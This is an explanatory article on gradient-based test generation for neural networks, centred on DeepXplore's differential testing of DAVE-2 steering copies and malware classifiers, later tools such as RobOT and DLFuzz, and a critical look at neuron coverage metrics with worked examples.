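# Gradient-based test generation for self-driving and malware classifiers, and the safety of testing vehicle perception

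## Neural networks that steer cars and flag malware, and why they are hard to test

Gradient-based test generation automatically finds inputs on which a neural network fails. The tester starts from a real example, such as a photograph taken through a car's windscreen, calculates how each pixel affects the network's output, and changes the pixels step by step until the output is wrong. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to networks that steer cars and to networks that classify Android apps and PDF files as malicious or benign. In one example, a network correctly steers left on a picture of a road but steers right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Both outputs were computed from still images, so no car crashed. Later researchers have disputed how realistic such pictures are and how much they reveal about accidents.

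### Neurons, weights and two uses of the gradient

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its unit, the neuron, takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. One common activation function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With inputs $x_1 \dots x_n$, weights $w_1 \dots w_n$, bias $b$ and activation function $\varphi$, the neuron's output is

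$$y = \varphi(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes the raw input, each later layer takes the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer produces the result. A network that sorts inputs into classes produces a probability for each class, such as 0.93 for malicious and 0.07 for benign, and these add up to one. The probabilities need not match real frequencies. Files that score 0.93 for malicious may well turn out to be malicious less than 93% of the time.

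Engineers set the weights by training the network, not by hand. They collect examples with the right answers, called labels, and define a loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs move away from the labels. Training software then repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed a little, and adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

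The search for test inputs uses the same calculus as training, but it changes the input and keeps the weights fixed. For example, a ReLU neuron with weights 2 and −1, inputs 3 and 4, and no bias outputs 2·3 − 1·4 = 2. Training uses the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, which is (3, 4), the same as the inputs. A tester uses the gradient with respect to the inputs, which is (2, −1), the same as the weights, so to get a larger output the tester raises the first input and lowers the second. In a deep network, the chain rule carries the calculation back through every layer to the input, giving a gradient with one entry for each pixel of a picture or each feature of a file. The tester can compute this gradient for the final output or for any neuron in the middle of the network.

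Computing the gradient is also fast. Pei and colleagues estimate that training VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, on 1.2 million images can take up to seven days on a single graphics card. A prediction and its gradient take about 120 milliseconds per image on the same card. However, the tester needs access to the network's weights, which makes this white-box testing. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes to the current input, so it gives a rough direction toward a failure but not necessarily the shortest route.

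### Networks that steer

Pei and colleagues tested DAVE-2, a driving network from the chip maker NVIDIA. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained it on about 72 hours of human driving, most of it in central New Jersey. The network takes one frame from a front-facing camera and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The radius is infinite on a straight line, but 1/r passes smoothly through zero between a left turn and a right turn. Of the nine layers, one normalises the image, five are convolutional (they slide the same small set of weights across the whole picture), and three connect every neuron to every neuron of the layer before. Training adjusted the network's roughly 250,000 weights to minimise the mean squared difference between its steering and the desired steering, without any labels for lane markings or other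 cars.

Recordings of competent driving contain few examples of recovering from mistakes, so a car steered by a network trained only on them would slowly drift off the road. The NVIDIA team therefore used two extra cameras and image warping to add frames showing the view from a car that was off-centre or at an angle. They labelled each frame with the steering needed to return the car to its proper place within two seconds.

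Bojarski and colleagues first tested the network in a simulator built from recorded video. They counted an intervention whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, and treated each one as six seconds when the network wasn't steering. In a road test, on a typical drive from Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, DAVE-2 steered about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Under the simulator's six-second rule, a score of 98% would mean an intervention every five minutes. That was impressive for such a small network but far from a driverless car, and they called for methods to verify the network's robustness.

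Pei and colleagues rebuilt DAVE-2 in three slightly different versions, using public data from a challenge run by Udacity, an online-education company. The data pair each windscreen-camera frame with the steering-wheel angle the human driver applied at that moment. There are 101,396 frames for training and 5,614 for testing. The three networks have reported accuracies between 99.91% and 99.96%, but these figures can mislead. "Accuracy" here means one minus the mean squared error, because a steering angle is continuous and right answers can't simply be counted. A network that was wrong by a full unit of angle on five test frames and perfect on the rest would also score 99.91%.

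The older and still more common design splits driving into modules. Perception software finds and tracks vehicles and pedestrians, prediction software estimates where they will go, a planner picks a path, and a controller turns the path into steering and braking. Engineers can check each module against its own target, but problems can arise where the modules connect. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception module may do well on detection metrics that have little to do with what the planner needs. End-to-end training, which DAVE-2 uses, avoids this mismatch by optimising the whole system for the final driving output.

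By 2026, "end-to-end" covers much more than networks that turn one camera frame into one steering angle. Guan and colleagues treat UniAD as the turning point. Its designers trained detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and planning together to improve the final plan. Newer designs add a learned model of how the scene will develop, or a language model whose reasoning informs the choice of action. Datasets have grown too. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 used 80,000 hours of driving data, according to KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which is about 1,100 times what DAVE-2 had.

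Companies disagree about how far to take this. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla scrapped its modular code for an end-to-end architecture, and the British firm Wayve trains a single network for the entire driving task. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, takes a middle course. Its *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model that its engineers train end to end but that also produces explicit representations of objects and road elements. Waymo's vice president of onboard software told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on single end-to-end systems introduces risks, and he argued in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that cameras alone are not enough. Waymo has a commercial interest in both conclusions,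 but it has also driven more than 200 million autonomous miles. According to a Japanese conference report, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), NVIDIA now pairs a reasoning model with a conventional driving stack; each proposes a path, and a third component picks one.

The gradient method used to test copies of DAVE-2 can be applied to any differentiable network whose weights the tester has. The specific failures it finds may not carry over to a modern car, which has other sensors and software that could catch a bad steering command. NVIDIA, which now calls the old system PilotNet, suggests using such a network as one layer alongside additional sensors and maps. White-box access also seems rare in practice. *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who test driving systems. Of these, 80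 worked on modular systems and 20 on end-to-end ones, and none of the 20 reported any white-box testing. The sample leans towards research institutes and the researchers' own contacts, so the proportions are rough.

### Networks that flag malware

A malware classifier reads only a fixed list of features, which a separate program extracts from the file. For an Android app, each feature is a yes or a no, such as whether the app requests permission to make phone calls or whether its code calls a restricted function. For a PDF, the features are mostly sizes and counts, such as the length of the file or the number of fonts. The networks that Pei and colleagues tested are small, with at most a few hundred neurons for apps and about 800 for PDFs, and they output a probability for each of two classes, malicious and benign.

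The gradient works for malware classifiers as it does for pictures, except that the tester has to turn it into whole steps, because an app either requests a permission or doesn't, while a pixel can get slightly darker. The altered list of features also still has to describe a file that someone could build and run.

### Missing answers and rare cases

Testing a program requires a test oracle, which is a way to decide whether the program's output is correct. A sorting program has an easy one, since anyone can check that the list is in order. For a neural network, the only oracle is usually a human label. In *On Testing Machine Learning Programs*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) explain that a network learns its rules from training data instead of having programmers write them, so nobody has a complete specification to check against. They consider labels a poor substitute because labelling by hand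 is expensive, slow and prone to error.

Test files for a malware classifier are hard to label. Even a security professional has trouble telling whether an executable file is malicious without running it. Running it safely requires an isolated environment and monitoring, which is slow for many thousands of files.

When a human drives, the car records the steering angle for each camera frame, so nobody has to label the frames by hand. This provides labels only for the frames as the camera recorded them. If a tester darkens a frame or shifts the viewpoint, no human driver has steered in response to the new image. The recorded angle is also not the only acceptable one. The same view of a junction can call for a left or right turn depending on where the car is going, and on an open road a range of angles would be acceptable.

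Even unlimited labels would leave a problem with which inputs get tested. The customary method is to hold back a random share of the data and measure performance on that. It gives a fair estimate of how a network does on ordinary inputs, as long as the data resemble what the network will meet in use. It is a bad way to find corner cases, meaning rare inputs or combinations of conditions on which a system may fail although it does well on ordinary data. Suppose some dangerous combination of glare and road layout turns up in one frame out of 100,000. A random test set the size of Udacity's, 5,614 frames, would have about a 5% chance of containing it at all, and if it did, a total failure on that frame would be one miss in 5,614. (Real frames come in runs of near-identical pictures, which makes the effective sample smaller still.)

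Pei and colleagues cite two real crashes as examples. A Google car hit a bus in 2016 because its software predicted, under a rare set of conditions, that the bus would yield. A Tesla on Autopilot hit a white trailer against a bright sky. The researchers assert that neither company had such a case in its test set, which is plausible, but they offer no direct evidence.

Software engineers have long used code coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests execute, to spot what their tests miss. If a bug only shows up when the input equals one particular 32-bit number, random inputs will trigger it about once in four billion tries, but a coverage report will show that the tests never reached the faulty line. Pei and colleagues checked whether code coverage helps with neural networks by running ten random inputs through each of their fifteen networks. The inputs executed 100% of the Python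 code for every network, and for most of the networks a single input was enough.

An ordinary program has branches, which send different inputs through different lines of code. A neural network's code multiplies, adds and applies the activation function in the same order whether the picture shows a sunny motorway or a foggy lane. Everything that distinguishes the two cases is in the weights and the numbers that flow through them, so full code coverage doesn't show which behaviour the tests have exercised. Pei and colleagues proposed counting active neurons instead of lines, and found that ten inputs that reached full code coverage never activated more than 34% of the neurons. That leaves room for improvement, but tests that activate more neurons will not necessarily find more faults.

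Security researchers had already found one way to produce failures on demand. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a network misclassifies it. Attackers can find such changes with the same input gradient that testers use. The small change also removes the need for a separate oracle, because if nobody can see a difference between the two pictures, the original label still holds. An attacker needs only one input that works and goes unnoticed, while a tester wants to find and fix many failures with different causes, preferably ones that could occur without an attacker, such as those caused by dusk or a dirty lens. The two goals are closer in malware detection, where an attacker wants a malicious file to pass as benign and a tester is looking for the same error.

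Dusk and dirt visibly change an image, so its old label can't be assumed to still apply. Someone has to look at the image again, or the test needs a substitute for the label. Pei and colleagues used other networks trained for the same task.

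## How gradient search finds inputs on which similar networks disagree

Software testers call this approach differential testing. They run several systems built for the same job on one input and treat disagreement as a sign of error. For example, a tester can compile one program with three different compilers and run the results. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler probably has a bug. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer in advance. Pei and colleagues list PDF viewers, web-encryption software and space-flight software among the earlier targets. Their system, called DeepXplore like the paper, applies the idea to neural networks and uses the gradient to create disagreements instead of waiting for them to turn up in the data.

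The search starts from a seed input, a real example on which all the networks agree. If it succeeds, it produces a difference-inducing input, an altered copy of the seed on which the networks disagree.

### One round of the search

The formulas are easiest to follow for networks that sort inputs into classes. The tester needs two or more trained networks, $F_1$ to $F_n$, access to their weights, and a set of seeds, which don't need labels. The search takes a seed $x$ that every network puts in the same class, $c$. Nobody checks whether $c$ is correct. The search then picks one network at random, $F_j$, and tries to change that network's answer while the others keep theirs. If $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, the search tries to increase

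$$obj_1(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]$$

This number grows when the other networks become more confident in class $c$ and when $F_j$ becomes less confident in it. The weight $\lambda_1$ sets how much the drop in $F_j$'s confidence counts compared with the confidence of the others.

DeepXplore also tries to activate neurons that earlier tests left inactive. It picks one such neuron, $n$, and adds that neuron's output, $f_n(x)$, with a weight $\lambda_2$:

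$$obj(x) = \sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] - \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] + \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Pei and colleagues added this term because a search for disagreement alone may keep finding the same weakness in slightly different forms.

The software now computes the gradient of the whole objective with respect to the input. It then filters the gradient through a domain constraint, a rule that limits how the search may change the input so that the result could still occur. For a change of lighting, the filter averages all the entries of the gradient and keeps only the sign of the average, so every pixel gets brighter by the same amount or every pixel gets darker by the same amount. If $G$ is the filtered gradient and $s$ the step size, the new input is

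$$x_{i+1} = x_i + s \cdot G$$

All the networks then process the new input. If they disagree, the software saves the input, records which neurons it activated, and moves on to the next seed. If they still agree, the software picks another inactive neuron and takes another step from the current input. It cycles through the seeds until the saved inputs have activated as many neurons as the tester asked for.

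Pei and colleagues considered handling the constraints with Lagrange multipliers, a more elegant and standard technique for building restrictions into an optimisation problem, but found most of their constraints hard to express that way. Filtering is crude but easy to reason about. The seed satisfies the constraint because it is a real example, and each filtered step preserves the constraint, so every picture the search produces satisfies it.

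### A worked example

Two tiny networks that look at only two pixels are enough to show how this works. Let $a$ and $b$ be the brightness of the pixels, where 0 is black and larger numbers are brighter, and let

$$F_1 = \sigma(2a + b - 1), \qquad F_2 = \sigma(a + 3b - 2)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Each network reports a car when its output is above 0.5. At the seed (1, 1), both sums are 2, so both networks output 0.881 and report a car. We use $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2 = 0$ and $s = 5$, and suppose the random draw picks $F_2$ as the network to change. The objective is then $F_1 - F_2$.

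The slope of $\sigma$ at 2 is 0.881 × 0.119, or about 0.105. The gradient of $F_1$ is 0.105 × (2, 1) = (0.210, 0.105), and the gradient of $F_2$ is 0.105 × (1, 3) = (0.105, 0.315). Subtracting the second gradient from the first gives (0.105, −0.210), so the search should brighten the first pixel and darken the second by twice as much. Multiplying this difference by five and adding it to the seed gives (1.525, −0.05).

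At that point, $F_1$ still outputs 0.881, because the extra brightness in $a$ exactly makes up for the loss in $b$. The output of $F_2$ falls to 0.349, so it no longer detects a car. The search has found a disagreement in one step, but $b$ is now negative, and no pixel can be darker than black. Clipping $b$ to 0 fixes this, and the networks still disagree.

A lighting constraint makes the search harder. If both pixels have to darken by the same amount, $F_2$ stops detecting a car when the darkening reaches 0.50, and $F_1$ stops at about 0.67. The networks disagree only between those two values.

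| Input | Pixels (a, b) | F1 | F2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (1, 1) | 0.881 | 0.881 | Both report a car |
| Free step | (1.525, −0.05) | 0.881 | 0.349 | Disagreement, impossible picture |
| Free step, clipped | (1.525, 0) | 0.886 | 0.383 | Disagreement |
| Both darkened by 0.6 | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.550 | 0.401 | Disagreement |
| Both darkened by 0.7 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.475 | 0.310 | Neither reports a car |

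The search can easily miss such a narrow window. Suppose each step changes both pixels by 0.2. The brightness goes from 1 to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and the third step produces a disagreement. With steps of 0.7, the brightness goes from 1 to 0.3 and then to 0, where clipping stops it. The gradient then points back up, so the brightness alternates between 0.7 and 0 and never lands in the window.

The step size has a similar effect on real networks. With photographs of everyday objects, Pei and colleagues needed 9.3 seconds on average to find the first disagreement at $s = 0.01$, 1.06 seconds at $s = 10$, and 6.66 seconds at $s = 100$. A suitable step size also depends on how confident the networks are. At an output of 0.999, the slope of $\sigma$ is about 0.001, roughly a hundred times smaller than in the example, so the same $s$ would barely change the input.

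Setting $\lambda_1$ too high can also make the search fail. With $\lambda_1 = 3$, the first step in the example would darken both pixels and, after clipping, end at (0.475, 0). Neither network reports a car there, because the large weight on lowering $F_2$ made the step lower $F_1$ too. A high $\lambda_2$ causes a different problem, since it shifts the search away from disagreement and toward activating inactive neurons. In one of Pei and colleagues' runs with 2,000 handwritten digits, raising $\lambda_2$ from 0 to 1 reduced the number of difference-inducing inputs from 871 to 776.

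### What the search found in steering networks

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets: handwritten digits, everyday photographs, Udacity's road frames, PDF files and Android apps. For each network, they drew 2,000 random seeds from the test data. They found 1,720 difference-inducing inputs for their closest copy of DAVE-2, 1,866 for a version with a different normalisation scheme, and 1,930 for a simplified version. These counts equal 86% to 97% of the number of seeds. Finding the first disagreement took about half a second on average on a laptop with a consumer graphics card. Further disagreements for the same seed tend to be easier to find.

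The speed and the counts are weak evidence that the gradient helped. Pei and colleagues demonstrated three kinds of image change (lighting, a single rectangle that blocks part of the view, and many small black specks), but they used only the lighting change for their counts. With that change, the gradient determines only whether the whole picture gets brighter or darker. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a tester could try a few dozen brightness levels for each frame and produce nearly the same pictures without calculating any gradient. Pei and colleagues compared how many neurons DeepXplore, random inputs and adversarial examples each activate, but not how many disagreements each finds. The gradient should matter much more when the search must choose where to put a rectangle, or which of thousands of app features to add.

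The timings for the steering networks are also odd. The average stayed between 0.50 and 0.55 seconds for every step size from 0.01 to 100. If the step size sets how much the brightness changes each round, the smallest steps should need far more rounds to reach the same picture. Perhaps fixed overhead, such as loading each frame, takes up most of the half second, or perhaps many frames were so close to a disagreement that almost any change would cause one.

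It isn't obvious what counts as a disagreement between steering networks. The objective above uses class probabilities, while a steering network outputs a single number. Two such networks almost never output exactly the same angle, so the tester needs a rule for how different the angles must be. Pei and colleagues do not give that rule in the paper. If any difference in sign were enough, steering very slightly left and very slightly right on a straight road would count as a failure. If the rule required a minimum gap between the angles, it might count two left turns of different sharpness, either of which could be safe. Without the rule, readers can't judge from the figure of 1,720 to 1,930 how serious the disagreements were.

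The best-known example looks serious. In the caption to a pair of road pictures, Pei and colleagues write that the self-driving car "crashes into the guardrail" on the darker one, and they repeated the caption in a shorter version of the paper, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2019. No car drove, even in a simulator, so the network never got a next frame on which it might have corrected itself.

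The number of difference-inducing inputs can be much larger than the number of separate faults. Pei and colleagues warn that, for images, a tester can inflate the count by making tiny changes to a picture that already causes a disagreement. A thousand dark frames may all expose the same weakness, such as too few dark roads in the training data.

### What disagreement can and can't reveal

Differential testing works well for compilers because a language standard defines what a program should do. If the same program prints different numbers when built with two compilers, both results usually can't be right. Steering has no such standard, and networks can disagree on a borderline case without any of them having a defect that an engineer could fix. Engineers often combine several networks into an ensemble because they expect the members to disagree sometimes and hope the average will be better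 than any one of them.

The method also can't detect errors that all the networks share. In the worked example, darkening both pixels by 0.7 makes both networks miss the car. If a person could still see the car, both networks would be wrong, which is arguably the worst result, but DeepXplore wouldn't save the picture. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this limit but consider it minor in practice, because developers build and train most networks independently and they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

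The three steering networks, variations on DAVE-2 trained on the same frames, were not very independent. Suppose each of three networks gets one in a hundred dark frames wrong. If their errors are independent, all three fail together on one frame in a million. If the errors come from a gap in the shared training data, all three may fail together on close to one frame in a hundred, and the test would miss nearly all of these failures.

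The search may also struggle when networks are very similar, because there may be almost no disagreements to find. Pei and colleagues tested this by training slightly different versions of LeNet-1, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and counting how many rounds the search needed, averaged over 100 seeds. When the training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, the search reached its limit of 1,000 rounds without finding a disagreement. It needed 616 rounds when they differed by 100 images and 257 when they differed by 10,000. Changes to the architecture were easier to detect. The search needed an average of 70 rounds when the networks differed by one filter (one set of sliding weights) per convolutional layer, and 19 when they differed by four.

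A company that retrains its driving network on a little more data each month would therefore struggle to test the new version against the old one this way. Comparing networks with different designs and training data would work better, and such networks should also share fewer errors. However, they will also disagree more often for harmless reasons, and someone has to sort through those cases.

Even when a disagreement comes from a real error, comparing two networks isn't enough to tell which one made it. With three or more, Pei and colleagues take a majority vote, assuming that the majority is more likely to be right.

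The search makes that vote less trustworthy. Its objective rewards changes that make the other networks more confident in the original class, so the search helps produce the majority that then decides the label. This does little harm if the picture still clearly shows the same thing, as it should after a modest change in brightness. But if the picture has changed so much that the original label no longer fits, the one network that disagrees may be the only one that is right. The seed's label could also have been wrong from the start, since the networks only had to agree on it, and in that case the search may have pushed one of them to the correct answer.

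A majority vote is even harder to apply to steering, because three networks might output a sharp left, a gentle left and straight ahead, which gives no majority. A tester could take the middle value, but it might not be safe.

### Retraining on the results

If the majority supplies reliable labels, the new inputs can serve as training data without manual labelling. Pei and colleagues tried this with three networks that read handwritten digits. They added 100 difference-inducing inputs to the 60,000 original training images, labelled them by majority vote, and trained the networks for five more passes through the data. For comparison, they did the same with 100 randomly selected inputs and with 100 adversarial examples. The networks retrained on DeepXplore's inputs gained 1 to 3% more accuracy on average than the others.

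The paper's claim that the method improves accuracy "by up to 3%" comes from this. Pei and colleagues did not retrain any steering network or malware classifier, so they give no evidence that the method improves a driving network. Voting is also much easier for reading digits, since there are ten possible answers and the networks are nearly always right.

The 3% lead is also puzzling. Pei and colleagues report that these three networks were 98.3% to 99.0% accurate before retraining, so none could gain even two percentage points. Either the comparison networks lost accuracy during retraining, or the experiment started from a lower baseline.

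In a second experiment, the researchers used disagreement to find corrupted training data. They trained one digit network on clean data and another on a copy in which 30% of the nines were labelled as ones. DeepXplore then generated inputs that the clean network classified as nines and the corrupted network classified as ones. By looking for the training images most similar to those inputs, the researchers correctly identified 95.6% of the mislabelled images. Disagreement is more informative here because the tester already knows which network to trust. But someone with a clean copy of the data could find the changed labels by comparing the two copies.

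### Searching a single network

Many testers have only one network. DLFuzz, a later tool, still uses the gradient but compares the network's answers before and after a small change to the input. It searches for a change that alters the answer and activates new neurons. As with adversarial examples, the change is small enough that the tester can use the original answer as the reference and doesn't need a second network. The original answer may have been wrong, however. The bigger drawback is that DLFuzz can't use the visible changes that make DeepXplore interesting for driving, such as dirt on the lens.

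Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, start from the purpose of the test inputs. Fixing a bug in ordinary software removes that bug, but retraining a network on a failed test may or may not make the network more robust. They therefore designed their search to find inputs that are useful for retraining. Its objective resembles DeepXplore's:

$$obj(x') = \sum_{i=2}^{k} P(c_i) - P(c_1) + \lambda \cdot FOL(x')$$

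Here $x'$ is the altered input, $c_1$ is the class the network gave to the seed, and $c_2$ to $c_k$ are the next-highest-scoring classes. RobOT contrasts one class with others within a single network, rather than one network with others as DeepXplore does. The last term replaces DeepXplore's term for the inactive neuron.

In its simplest version, FOL (first-order loss) is the length of the loss gradient at $x'$ multiplied by the largest distance the search may move from the seed. A value near zero means the loss has levelled off. On an input that fools the network, this suggests the search has reached a peak, where the network is about as wrong as it can get nearby. The loss is also flat where a network is confidently right, so RobOT saves an input only if the network's answer has changed. Of these inputs, it saves those with very low FOL and those with rising FOL, to get a mixture of strong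 and weak examples.

Wang and colleagues compared their search, RobOT, with ADAPT, a tool that tries to activate as many neurons as possible, on four datasets of small images. After 20 minutes on each dataset, RobOT had produced fewer inputs than ADAPT (about 13,700 on average, against 17,900), but retraining on them improved robustness more (by 51% on average, against 34%). They measured robustness as accuracy on adversarial examples from two standard attacks. Both attacks follow the gradient, so the test suits RobOT, which is built around the gradient of the loss. The results are weak evidence about robustness to fog or glare, and the experiments included no steering or malware networks.

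Wang and colleagues also retrained networks on inputs from the older tools. Robustness improved by an average of 48% with DeepXplore's inputs and 31% with DLFuzz's. In another experiment, networks retrained on adversarial examples were 19% less robust on DeepXplore's inputs than on adversarial examples, and 26% less robust on DLFuzz's. A network trained to resist one kind of search can still be vulnerable to another, which is a good reason to use more than one.

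### Searching without gradients

Some testers use a fuzzer instead of the gradient. A fuzzer is a program that makes many random changes to an input and keeps the promising results for further changes. For neural networks, an input is usually promising if it activates the network in a new way. DeepHunter picks its seeds at random and, according to Wang and colleagues, guides the search with several finer-grained versions of neuron coverage. TensorFuzz, from Google's AI researchers, keeps an input if its pattern of activations is far enough from every earlier pattern.

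Random search is less efficient than following the gradient when an input has many values. If a picture has 10,000 pixel values, a small random step will typically change the output by only about a hundredth as much as a step of the same length along the gradient, so a fuzzer has to take a great many steps to compensate. When there are few things to change, such as brightness alone or brightness and rotation, random trials or a simple sweep may work just as well.

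Fuzzers are most useful where the gradient is missing or misleading. Engineers may want to add rain with image-editing software, which doesn't supply a gradient. They may also be looking for a failure that no smooth objective leads towards, such as a calculation that overflows and returns something that isn't a number. Engineers also round a network's weights and activations so that it runs on cheaper chips, and they need to find inputs on which the compressed copy behaves differently. Rounding gives a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and the two versions are so similar that a search like DeepXplore's may run out of time.

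DeepXplore is a reasonable choice for a tester who has several independently built networks and access to their weights, especially when visible changes to an input leave it without a trustworthy label. RobOT suits a tester who has one network and wants to harden it against adversarial examples, and DLFuzz is a simpler option for finding failures close to known inputs. DeepHunter and TensorFuzz don't need gradients, but they do need the network's internal activations, so they don't help an outsider who can see only its outputs. They also use those activations to decide which inputs to keep, so they depend even more than DeepXplore on whether new activations lead to new faults.

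## Neuron coverage and whether it finds more faults

Neuron coverage is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. Pei and colleagues introduced it as a substitute for code coverage. DeepXplore uses it twice, as a term in the search objective and as the rule for when to stop. With $T$ for the set of test inputs, $N$ for the set of neurons, $out(n, x)$ for the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$, and $t$ for the threshold, the formula is

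$$NCov(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ out(n, x) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

The formula in the DeepXplore paper has "for all inputs" (∀) where this one has "there is an input" (∃). Read literally, it would count only the neurons that every test activates, so adding tests could never raise coverage. This must be a slip, because elsewhere in the paper Pei and colleagues count a neuron as covered if it exceeds the threshold "for at least one input", and their search would make no sense otherwise. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reprints the formula with the same slip.

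### How the threshold changes the score

Some layers produce much larger numbers than others, so Pei and colleagues rescale the outputs of a layer before they compare them with $t$. On each input, the weakest neuron in the layer gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. Here are some made-up rescaled outputs for a layer of five neurons and two tests:

| Neuron | Test 1 | Test 2 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
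| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Coverage is 80% at $t = 0$, 60% at $t = 0.5$ and 40% at $t = 0.75$. (Under the literal "for all" formula it would be zero at $t = 0.5$, since no neuron exceeds 0.5 on both tests.)

The effect is much larger in real networks. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the coverage of unaltered road frames on DAVE-2 and got 78% at $t = 0$, 13% at $t = 0.2$, 2.5% at $t = 0.5$ and 0.7% at $t = 0.75$. A coverage figure is therefore meaningless without its threshold, and there is no agreed way to pick the threshold.

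Coverage scores also depend on what counts as a neuron. Pei and colleagues count 1,560 neurons in their copy of DAVE-2, while Harel-Canada and colleagues count 82,669 in the same copy. The counts probably differ because a convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions in the picture. A tester can count the filter as one neuron and average its outputs, or count each position as a separate neuron. Both methods are defensible, but their coverage scores aren't comparable.

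### Finer ways to count

A single yes or no per neuron is coarse, so later researchers divided the outputs more finely. Suppose a neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 on the training data, and three tests produce 3, 3.5 and 12.

K-multisection neuron coverage splits the training range into $k$ equal sections and measures the share that the tests reach. With $k = 5$, the outputs 3 and 3.5 both land in the section from 2 to 4, and 12 lands in none, so the tests cover one section out of five. Neuron boundary coverage counts only outputs outside the training range. Here, 12 is above the range and no output is below the range, so the tests cover one of the neuron's two outer regions. A variant called strong neuron activation coverage counts only the upper region.

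Tests that score well on one of these measures can score badly on another. For example, a large set of ordinary road frames can have high k-multisection coverage but low boundary coverage, while a few bizarre images can have the reverse.

Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that are among the $k$ strongest in their layer on at least one test. Surprise coverage measures how far each input's whole activation pattern is from the patterns the training data produced. It divides the range of distances into buckets and calculates the share of buckets that the tests reach. A test set needs both familiar and strange inputs to reach every bucket.

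Other researchers count combinations of neurons, or paths through several layers. These measures come closer to describing what a network computes, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) left some of these measures out of its experiments because the computation they require grows exponentially.

### The original case for coverage

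Pei and colleagues argue that each neuron tends to learn its own feature of the input, so tests that activate more neurons exercise more of what the network has learned. They illustrate this with a network that tells faces from cars. Suppose it has a neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red, and it mistakes a face with a red nose for a car. Ordinary tests would probably miss this fault because they are unlikely to include such a face.

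The example is a good argument for testing rare combinations, but neuron coverage doesn't record combinations. A test set with one ordinary face and one red car would activate both neurons, so the coverage score would not show that a clown was missing.

Their experiments give better support. In a digit-reading network with 268 neurons, each image activated about 84. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average, while two images of different digits shared 46. So activations at least roughly reflect what is in the picture, and a more varied set of images should cover more neurons.

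For the same number of inputs, DeepXplore's inputs activated 34.4% more neurons on average than random ones and 33.2% more than adversarial examples. This shows that its search is good at activating neurons, which is part of its objective, but it isn't evidence that activating more neurons exposes more faults.

The closest they come to testing that is an experiment with 2,000 handwritten digits, which they ran three times with and without the coverage term:

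| Run | Neuron coverage | Diversity | Difference-inducing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

In every run, the coverage term increased diversity and reduced the number of disagreements. Pei and colleagues consider the added diversity worth the loss of some disagreements, but they didn't count how many separate faults the inputs exposed.

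"Diversity" is also too strong a name for the measure, which is the average total pixel difference between each generated image and its seed. It doesn't measure how much the generated images differ from each other. Because the experiment allowed only lighting changes, a higher score mostly means that the search brightened or darkened the digits more.

Coverage is also a weak stopping rule, because a network can reach full coverage before it has been thoroughly tested. Starting from 12 road frames, DeepXplore reached 100% coverage of each steering network in 10 to 12 seconds, with the threshold at zero and the fully connected layers left out because some of their neurons are very hard to activate.

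### What happens when a search pursues coverage

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether coverage goes together with finding faults. They started from two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across the neurons of a layer. For one of the attacks, the search looks for a change $\delta$ to the image $x$ that minimises

$$a \cdot L(h(x+\delta), y) + \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty + \lambda \sum_{l} div(out_l(x+\delta),\, U)$$

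The first term falls as the network $h$ moves away from the correct answer $y$, and $a$ sets its weight. The second is the largest change to any pixel, so it keeps the alteration small. The third measures how far the activations in each layer $l$ are from being perfectly even ($U$). A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to even activity, which tends to activate neurons that were inactive before.

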